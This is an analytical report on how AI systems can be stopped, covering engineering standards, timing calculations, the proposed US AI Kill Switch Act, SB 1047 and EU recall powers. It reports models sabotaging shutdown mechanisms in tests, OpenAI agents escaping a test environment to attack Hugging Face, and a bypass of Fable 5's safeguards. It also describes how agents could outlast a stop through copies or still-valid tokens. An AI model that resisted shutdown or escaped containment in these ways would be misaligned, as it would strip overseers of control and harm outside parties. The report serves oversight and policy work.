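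ISO/IEC also defines an "out of control state", in which a system cannot receive control instructions or carry them out. Causes can include a broken connection, a lack of resources and a security problem. A stop button that depends on the same overloaded server as the agent could fail just when someone needs it. A separate route for the stop command would address this, as would a design in which the agent halts if it loses contact with its supervisor.

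Whether a consequence is "unwanted" depends on whose wishes count. In the specification's example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. ISO/IEC treats this as a failure to work as specified, which doesn't by itself make the state unsafe. The lender might agree because it has lost only a little business, but the applicant might lose a house, and the AI Act addresses risks to people's fundamental rights. A provider that uses this definition should therefore list whose interests it considered.

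The specification also notes that a system can work exactly as specified while in an unsafe state. Recital 73 has a weakness here because it links stopping to a system that doesn't perform as intended. An overseer may also need to stop a system that performs exactly as intended, because its designers overlooked something.

A safe state may also be safe only for a limited time. If the bank halts its loan system on Monday and holds every open application, the applicants can probably wait a day, but by Friday some may have lost the homes they wanted to buy. Holding all applications is then safe only if staff can process the urgent ones by hand, and the provider should record how long that arrangement can last.

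ISO/IEC allows a system that fails to reach its intended state to return to its original state and either try again or stay there. This makes sense for a failed software update, but in an emergency stop the original state is the dangerous one. A failed stop therefore needs a second method, such as cutting off the system's access to other software.

### How machines stop

Engineering standards for stopping machines have a longer history and are more precise. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines. Both standards must be bought. Perez quotes ISO 13850 as requiring a function that is "initiated by a single human action" and overrides all other functions, and quotes IEC 60204-1 on stop categories 0 and 1. The description of category 2 below follows common engineering usage. The last column is an analogy and comes from neither standard.

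| Stop category | On a machine | For a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | The agent loses all access immediately, even halfway through a payment |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, and then the power goes off | The program finishes or cancels the current payment, passes open invoices to staff and then loses access |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and the power stays on | The program pauses but keeps its access to the bank |

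A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is often not the safest option. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after the power goes off, while a brake that needs power can stop it in seconds. An abrupt halt is worse still in a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure in check. As Perez explains, operators shut a plant down in a set order, and engineers commonly design its automatic shutdown so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state.

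An emergency stop on a machine has to be category 0 or 1, both of which cut power, because a machine that still has power could start moving again. Similarly, a pause that leaves an AI agent's access in place is convenient for maintenance but is a poor emergency stop, because a software fault could end the pause.

For most agents, the best design is probably a category 1 stop with a deadline. The agent might have five seconds to finish its current payment and record any unfinished work. Then a separate system would remove its access, even if it had not finished. Without the deadline, a faulty agent could delay its shutdown indefinitely.

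### How trading firms stop

Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to, including orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. It must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

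This rule is far easier to check than Article 14(4)(e). An assessor could place 500 test orders on three venues, trigger the function and count the orders that remain. The rules also require trading venues to have their own kill function, which they can use when a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. The AI Act doesn't require a second stop of this kind for high-risk systems.

The rule on cancelling orders is precise partly because it covers little. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so a firm that has bought a million shares by mistake still owns them and may lose money if the price falls. It also doesn't prevent the algorithm from sending new orders a second later, so the firm also has to disable the algorithm, preferably first.

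In August 2012 a fault at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market over about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company, it lost more than $460 million on the resulting trades. At one point Knight's staff made the fault worse by removing new software from the servers where it worked correctly. The company mainly had trouble diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do, and a faster stop button alone wouldn't have saved it.

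### Stopping faster than the harm

A stop works only if the whole process takes less time than the harm. Counting from the moment the fault begins:

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(shut down) < t(harm)

A provider may advertise a shutdown time of one second, but that excludes the time it takes for an alert to arrive and for someone to decide to stop the system. If the alert arrives after ten minutes and a manager needs five more to decide, stopping the system takes 15 minutes and one second.

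Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each taking one action every two seconds. Together they take 100 actions a second. If an alert takes 5 seconds, a person decides in 20 and the shutdown takes 5, the delay is 30 seconds and the agents take 3,000 further actions after the fault begins. Different arrangements change the result considerably:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
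| A person decides, 30 seconds in all | 100 × 30 | 3,000 |
| The shutdown takes 1 second instead of 5 | 100 × 26 | 2,600 |
| An automatic stop, 6 seconds in all | 100 × 6 | 600 |
| A person decides, but each agent may act only once a minute | 200 × 0.5 | 100 |
| A person decides, and every agent starts a copy of itself every 10 seconds | 1,000 + 2,000 + 4,000 | 7,000 |

Making the shutdown faster helps little here, because the person's decision takes most of the time. The speed limit helps most, though it makes the agents 30 times slower in normal operation. Perez draws a similar lesson from railways, where no rule can directly shorten a train's braking distance, but a speed limit can keep it short enough.

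Whether 3,000 actions are too many depends on what the agents are doing. If they are sorting old photographs, someone can put the files back. If they are paying invoices, a ten-minute hold on each payment would keep the money for all 3,000 in the account, because t(harm) would then be longer than the time needed to stop the agents.

Earlier detection also helps. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor caught 94.7% of agents' rule violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent acts every two seconds, that gives about seven seconds of warning, which is enough for an automatic stop but very little for a person who first has to read the alert.

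People may also hesitate even when they know the rule. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the aircraft's approach to the runway is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of such approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. A provider that assumes an overseer will stop the system within 20 seconds should therefore have timed real staff in an unannounced drill.

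### Reaction time in the European draft

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears to deal with this problem. DIN's contents list gives only the headings, which include clause 5.2.2, "Reaction timeframe", and clause 5.2.4, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention".

Both clauses come under risk management, shortly after one on identifying risk scenarios. This suggests that the provider works out a reaction time for each scenario and that the standard sets no single limit. This would make sense, since a loan system and an insulin pump need very different limits. But the clause would be checkable only if it required the provider to state all three times, measure them under full load and justify its estimate of how quickly the harm occurs.

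Clause 5.2.4 would presumably apply to the 200 agents if they could do serious harm within 25 seconds, because the alert and the decision alone take that long. The obvious solution is an automatic stop, and Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes one in which the machine stops itself before calling a person. Article 14 still requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, so the agents would still need the button as well as the automatic stop.

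Clause 5.7.5, "Safe state transition", follows the clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. The draft probably turns Article 14(4)(e) into requirements here, since no heading in the contents list contains the word "stop" or "interrupt". The clause is about a page long at most, which is enough for a good general rule, such as a duty to define the safe state and test the transition to it, but hardly enough to cover cars, hospitals and payment agents separately.

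### Asking a model to stop and cutting it off

Typing "stop" into a chat window adds an instruction to a language model's input, where the task and other text can outweigh it. This differs from pressing a stop button. The model itself only produces output. Perez explains that a model that tries to send an email emits a request, and the email goes out only if the program running the model carries out that request.

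A provider can't treat an instruction to allow shutdown as a stop function, because the model may not obey it. Perez cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction into the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over the user's instructions. The scenarios were artificial, so the tests don't measure how often models resist in ordinary use.

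Other methods act on the software and equipment around the model:

| Where the stop acts | What someone does | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Tells it to stop | Everything, if its next output is another action |
| The program running the model | Ends the program | Scheduled tasks and copies of the agent elsewhere |
| Permissions | Revokes passwords, digital keys and access to tools | The model's output, and sessions that other services still accept |
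| Computing power | Shuts down the servers | Instructions already sent, and copies on other servers |
| The target | Blocks the agent at the bank or website it is using | The agent's activity everywhere else |

Revoking permissions is often the best first step, because it leaves the program running and able to report what it was doing. But revocation may not take effect immediately. Some services check only an access token's signature and expiry time, so a token can keep working after it has been revoked. If the 200 agents hold tokens that last another 15 minutes, they can take 90,000 more actions. Short-lived tokens reduce this delay, and services can avoid it by checking every request against a current list of revoked tokens.

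Cutting off the computing power stops the model directly, whether or not it responds to a stop command. It is also the least selective method, since it can shut down the program that would have cancelled the scheduled payments, along with unrelated software on the same servers. It therefore makes more sense as a backup to the other methods.

Perez argues that the program around a model is conventional software, and that conventional measures such as closing an account will stop it whatever the model produces. This is right for an agent with narrow permissions, but less certain for one that can create accounts or rent servers, because such an agent could have obtained access the company has no record of.

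The target of an attack by AI agents can block the attack without stopping the agents themselves. In July 2026, agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal OpenAI test, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but it couldn't halt the agents because they were running on someone else's computers. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face stopped it.

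Perez also coded 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, with two language models making the initial judgements. In 35 incidents, an autonomous system could in principle have been stopped, but no means of stopping it was in place. Thirty of these lacked a technical means, and the other five lacked legal authority. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The classification of autonomy was also among the least reliable in the study, so these figures are weak evidence about software agents.

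### A car at speed

A self-driving car on a motorway is a good test of the definition because halting it can be the most dangerous option. If someone cuts the power to the driving software at 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres every second with nothing steering it. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the EU's vehicle approval rules cover them, but systems that fall under Article 14 can pose the same problem.

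UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts braking to a stop, and normally limits that braking to 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking. It therefore takes about 19 seconds and 524 metres to stop, and must be steered throughout.

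If the driving software itself is faulty, a second, simpler system has to stop the car. This stop function is almost a small driving system of its own, and an assessor has to test it as one. Where the car stops also matters, because a car halted in the middle lane isn't in a safe state if the next lorry can't stop in time.

People may also disagree about when the car has stopped properly. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Perez counts this as one of only two cases in the data of a system resisting a stop. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the officer wanted the car to halt at once and the software was moving it to a safe state.

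### A hospital alarm that falls silent

Suppose an AI system monitors the heart rate and breathing of 30 patients and alerts a nurse when one is getting worse. At 3 a.m. it starts producing a false alarm every minute, so the nurse in charge stops it. The ward is now as quiet as it would be if every patient were well, but if a patient's breathing fails at 3:20, the system won't alert anyone.

Simply turning this system off is unsafe. A better stop would switch each bedside monitor to a simple alarm with fixed limits, show on every screen that the AI system is off, and call in extra staff. The fixed limits will miss some slow declines that the AI system would have caught, so the hospital also has to decide how long it can manage this way. The provider can build the switch to simple alarms, but only the hospital can make sure that extra staff are available, including at night.

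Dependence on a system tends to grow after installation. If the hospital reduces its night staff because the alarms work well, a fallback that was adequate in the first year may be inadequate by the third, even with the same software. Hospitals should therefore repeat the test with their current staff. Perez gives a larger example of the same problem, a hypothetical agent that cuts power to a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent doesn't immediately restore the water supply, because the plants need days to recover.

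### An agent halfway through a transaction

A manufacturer's AI agent pays an invoice in three steps: it instructs the bank, marks the invoice as paid and notifies the supplier. If someone stops it after the first step, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid. An employee who takes over the next morning may pay it again, a loss that might not have happened if the faulty agent had been left running.

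Database engineers avoid this with transactions. ISO/IEC includes the same idea in its specification, which defines an atomic operation as one that is "guaranteed to be either performed or not performed". If all three steps formed one atomic operation, a stop could not leave the invoice half paid.

Undoing earlier steps when a later one fails is fairly easy within one company's database, but the bank and the supplier have separate systems, and the agent can't withdraw an email it has already sent. The manufacturer can record each payment under a unique number before the agent sends it, and arrange for the bank to reject any second payment with the same number. After a stop, staff can compare the record with the bank's list and finish or cancel any open payments.

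Until staff establish which invoices have been paid, the system is in an unsafe state under ISO/IEC's note, even though the agent is off. An assessor should interrupt the agent between each pair of steps and check that staff can establish what happened. Perez notes that many agents already in use lack the safeguards that would make this possible, such as a way to roll back unfinished work.

### A model that others have copied

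Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can take down the download page and shut off its own servers, but it cannot stop copies that people have already downloaded. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% delete it on request, 100 copies remain, and any of the 100 owners can make more. The developer also cannot stop copies run from stolen weights.

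Article 14(4)(e) doesn't directly raise the problem of stopping a model everywhere it runs, because it applies to high-risk systems, not to models as such. A company that builds loan software on a downloaded model can give its bank customers a working stop button, which halts that software without having to halt the model elsewhere.

Stopping an AI system is difficult when the danger lies in the model itself, for example if it turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, because there is no single system to halt and no complete list of people who could halt the copies. Perez found no rules on stopping addressed to the websites that distribute models among 40 AI governance instruments. A government could order a shutdown, but it could enforce the order only against owners of copies whom the authorities can find.

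Open weights benefit people who depend on a system. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, and the developer can't shut off the hospital's alarms remotely. The developer's inability to stop the model protects some users but endangers other people. Which effect is larger depends on what the model can do, and the developer has to judge that before publishing the weights because it can't recall them afterwards.

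## Who can order a shutdown

The ability to stop an AI system and the legal authority to order it stopped can belong to different organizations. If the loan system began refusing every applicant, an engineer at the software company could probably halt it for all 40 banks within minutes, but the company's contracts might not allow that. The financial supervisor has legal powers over the system but cannot halt it directly. A government that wants an AI system stopped therefore usually has to order a company to stop it, which requires a law that permits the order and a company that can carry it out.

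### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, without a law written for the purpose, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had released the two models, which were versions of the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

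Rozenshtein (2026) analysed the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* three days after it was issued, when the government had not published its legal basis. He thought it most likely rested on the Export Administration Regulations, which treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The regulations also let the department impose a licence requirement immediately, by letter. Nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

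The regulations do not easily apply to a model that customers use over the internet, because the customers never receive its weights and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser quoted by Rozenshtein, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.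 It added that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company also agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

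This forced stop worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers it could control. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but the company could not do that in time without excluding everyone. The directive also closed access without halting the model itself, since Anthropic's American employees could apparently have kept running it. Closing access may be enough if the worry is what users might do with a model, but it would not help if the model were misbehaving inside the company.

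### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The bill's sponsors cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The models behind it included the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The description here follows the text that Lieu's office published, dated 13 July.

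A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it operates such a technology, or a system that incorporates one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. Together with its affiliates, it must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Non-commercial uses are exempt, and the Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year.

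Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, reads this as covering the leading developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, but not ordinary business users. The loan software company and its banks would almost certainly not be covered. A start-up with the world's most capable model would also not be covered until the year after its revenue reached $500 million, unless the department changed the definition.

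Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as a risk;
- shut the technology down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The term might also cover the programs around the model, and would need to if the aim is to stop agents and the actions they have already scheduled.

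Slowing a system down is not on this list, although *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as a required ability. It is one of the graduated measures that the department must consider when writing its rules. The department could require companies to be able to throttle a model's speed, its users' access or its computing power, disable a single capability, or move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it only has to consider these things, so the final rules could leave them out.

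### When the government could give the order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would decide through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident. The sponsors' announcement states that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June withdrawal and the July attack, so these are fair tests of the list:

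| Covered incident | Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Attack by OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one | No | None reported |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | No | None reported |
| Concealment by the technology of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None reported | Possibly |
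| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Doubtful, since people steered the model | Probably, if it counts as outside testing |

All four exclude anything that happens during red-teaming (simulated attacks to find a system's flaws) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during such a test. The department could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. A court might agree, but it is strange that the bill leaves this open when the attack was a main reason for introducing it.

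The June case fits the list even less well, because tricking a model into finding software flaws is misuse, and misuse alone is not on the list. Under this text, the government would probably have had no power to order Fable 5 offline.

The list of triggers is too narrow for some emergencies, because the Secretary may act only once an incident "has occurred". Even if a model's unintended conduct had killed nine people, the Secretary could not use the second trigger and would have to show concealment or loss of control instead. The concealment and loss-of-control triggers have no minimum level of harm, so they can also cover some trivial faults. An office assistant that deletes a spreadsheet against its user's wishes and hides this from a monitor could arguably meet both.

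Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That may suit an investigation, but it is very slow for an emergency power, because the department can't order a halt to an incident it hasn't heard about. During the July attack, it would have been unclear whom to order to shut down the agents, because even OpenAI did not know they were its own.

### Orders, records and appeals

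An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes the design as restricting a system first and shutting it down only when milder measures would not be enough. The text is somewhat weaker, because it doesn't require the department to try a milder measure first or to explain why one would fail.

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data it collects on how the system runs). It must also notify users where practicable and confirm to the department that it has carried out the order. Preserving the weights lets investigators run the same model later, even if the company has replaced it with a corrected version. But the duty to preserve data begins with the order, so the company may already have deleted the logs from the first hours of the incident. The bill also doesn't require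 the telemetry to be tamper-evident.

The department would then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review. This is the only check of the shutdown function that the bill itself requires, and it comes after the emergency. The department's rules, due 90 days after the bill becomes law, could require companies to test the function beforehand. Its voluntary standards for shutting systems down are not due until day 180, so companies might have to build the function three months before the standards are published.

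Penalties run up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an order. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would owe a full year's revenue from the technology after 25 days. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, this exception covers a shutdown function that fails when the government orders its use. A company that took 29 days to repair it would avoid up to $580 million in penalties. The exception makes sense for a late form, but it should not apply to emergency orders.

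The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A hospital or business that depends on the model could not appeal. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system, so a temporary halt could last until the Secretary or a court ends it.

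At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic Caucus in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise, the bill lapses and has to be reintroduced in the new Congress, which convenes on 3 January. On 1 December, Lieu also announced plans for a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). The new bill might be a better place for a duty to test shutdown functions.

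In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators of both parties expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance.

### California's earlier attempt

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for some modified versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

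SB 1047 was clearer than H.R. 9917 about what had to stop. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of the model and all derivatives under the developer's control, so it excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed their own shutdown function for customers training such models, which would have provided a second way to shut a model down if the developer's failed.

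The shutdown function also had to exist before training began, so the requirement would have covered an unreleased model during a test, the stage at which the July 2026 incident started. The developer had to describe in advance when it would use the function, and take account of possible disruption to critical infrastructure. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The auditor might not have tested the function, but would at least have had reason to ask whether it worked.

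SB 1047 gave no official the power to order a shutdown on the spot. It mainly required developers to be able to carry one out, and left them to decide when. If a developer broke the law, the state's Attorney General could go to court to compel a shutdown. H.R. 9917 adds a power for the government to order one directly.

Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection applies even more to H.R. 9917, because it adds a revenue test to a similar cost threshold. The objection is a good reason to extend such a law to other dangerous models, but it does little to justify leaving the largest ones without a shutdown function.

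### Withdrawal, recall and a halt in the EU

The EU's AI Act already gives authorities powers over AI systems that present a risk, but these powers come from product safety law, which is mostly about getting faulty goods off the market. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, and recall as getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use.

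Suppose the financial supervisor finds that the loan software treats some applicants unlawfully. If it orders a withdrawal, the software company can't sell the system to more banks, but the 40 banks that already have it can keep using it to refuse applicants. A recall also applies to those banks. By contrast, a halt under Article 14 takes effect at once but leaves the product on the market, so the bank may restart it the same afternoon.

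Even a badly handled recall can meet the definition, which is satisfied once nobody can use the system, whether or not anyone has dealt with the open applications. Article 14 requires a halt in a safe state, but the definition of recall doesn't mention one.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. The provider must do this even if no authority orders it to. Like the other high-risk duties, this one does not apply yet.

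Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system and sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can take provisional measures, such as banning the system from the national market. Companies normally have a right to be heard before the decision, but in urgent cases the authority can hear them afterwards.

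Fifteen working days is a reasonable limit for fixing a biased scoring formula. A payment agent that acts every two seconds would take hundreds of thousands of further actions in that time, so an authority would have to set a much shorter deadline. Somebody would still have to stop the agent in the meantime, and the Act leaves that to the provider, the bank and their overseers.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. The European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding. If the provider doesn't comply with a request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover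 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so their meaning for a model is less clear. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could block European customers and continue to serve everyone else. The June order shows that companies can't always separate customers at short notice, although they can usually identify a customer's country more easily than their nationality. A recall could not reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

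### The case for a government power

A company deciding whether to shut down its best model bears most of the losses from stopping it but only part of the harm from leaving it running. A shutdown immediately reduces revenue and annoys customers, while the victims of a model left running may be people who never used it, such as Hugging Face, which was not running the OpenAI agents that harmed it. Even a well-meaning company might wait for one more test result. This is the usual argument for safety regulation, and it applies to AI as well as to factories.

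Lieu compares the proposed power with the recall of contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars. The comparison supports giving a public authority some power over dangerous products. It is a weaker argument for an emergency halt, because a car recall doesn't stop every affected car on the road at once. Such a recall is closer to the European powers of withdrawal and recall.

Lieu's better argument draws on events in June, when the government was worried enough about a model to force it offline. It used trade law because it had nothing more suitable, and it had no defined thresholds or intermediate options. Lieu writes that emergencies "are the wrong time to invent procedure". Anthropic, whose model was forced offline, also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is set out in statute and is transparent, fair and based on technical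 facts.

The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As described, the question was whether companies should have that capability, so the result doesn't measure support for letting the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when to use it.

### Unclear triggers

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the person who would use it. The bill only partly specifies what would be shut off, because it lists possible actions without defining a shutdown. The objection seems right about when use would be justified, given how little harm the concealment and loss-of-control triggers require.

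The June order had no published trigger. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. If a foreign group was the officials' real concern, a new filter on Fable 5 would not have resolved it, so judging whether the order achieved anything depends partly on what triggered it.

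R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI company's models every time someone reports a vulnerability. All software has vulnerabilities, so with a threshold that low, the government could always use the power. Lieu answers this kind of concern by saying that a statute would set thresholds in advance. That is true, and even the bill's loose triggers are better than none. But the bill leaves the export-control powers in place, so an administration that found the new procedure too slow could still send another letter.

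### Harm to people who depend on the model

Kohli (2026) complained in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that businesses lost a tool overnight in June. The damage was limited because customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Shutting down all of an AI company's services would be much worse, particularly for a hospital that relied on them for alarms or triage.

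H.R. 9917 addresses this in part by directing the department to consider backups, earlier versions and the risk to critical infrastructure. It also requires notice to users, but only after the order and where practicable. A better rule would require the company to keep an earlier version ready and test the switch to it, since an untested fallback may fail when the main system goes down.

Foreign users have the added worry of depending on a government they can't vote out. Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI, according to Sobhan. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He may well be right, but a European hospital would lose its model whatever the motive. Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to counter talk of an American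 kill switch, according to a Reuters report cited in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

### Abuse of the power

An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the same administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to treat it as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order. A company might suspect from these facts that the order was a punishment, though they don't prove it. A secret letter that states no standard also gives the company little to argue against.

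Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had. H.R. 9917 would be more answerable, with a list of incidents, a report to Congress and court review. But the Secretary would determine that an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the first appeal before a judge was involved. Having each order expire unless a court confirmed it within a few days would keep the emergency power and make it harder to misuse.

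The power to single out individual users also needs tighter wording. Companies must be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the service's terms. The text doesn't clearly require them to suspend an account when asked, but a company that depends on the department's goodwill might find it hard to refuse, even if the account belonged to a newspaper.

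### Cost, open weights and attackers

Bhargava expects some opposition because the functions are costly to build and many existing systems lack them. Lieu denies that the bill would slow innovation. In a CNBC interview that his office republished as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he compared the bill to crash testing for cars and said it doesn't affect how companies build their models. The comparison fits poorly because manufacturers crash-test cars before selling them, while this bill requires no test until after an emergency. His claim about innovation is still reasonable. Anthropic cut off two models within hours in June without any such law, so the largest hosted services already have at least a crude version of the function.

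In the same interview, Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, though he did not rule out including them in an alert system later. The power would therefore be strongest against companies that keep control of their models.

A shutdown function also gives attackers a target. A criminal who took over a developer's controls could cut off millions of users at once or demand a ransom for restoring access. An attacker might also forge a government order, and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day would have a reason to obey quickly and verify the order later. Lieu's article and interview don't address this risk. The bill partly reduces it by leaving the switch with each company, so the department has no central switch for an attacker to take over. Companies could reduce it further by confirming every order through a second channel and requiring two employees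 to approve a full shutdown, although both steps take time that an emergency may not allow.

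## Controllability in Chinese standards

Chinese policy often uses one word, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), for inspection, correction and shutdown. Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of the technology company Tencent, gave a typical account in 崔 (2026), *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. For Zhu, an agent's behaviour is controllable if its identity and permissions have clear limits, and if people can monitor it, intervene and stop it at every stage. Zhu listed traceability separately, while the government's May 2026 policy on agents puts traceable records under behavioural control.

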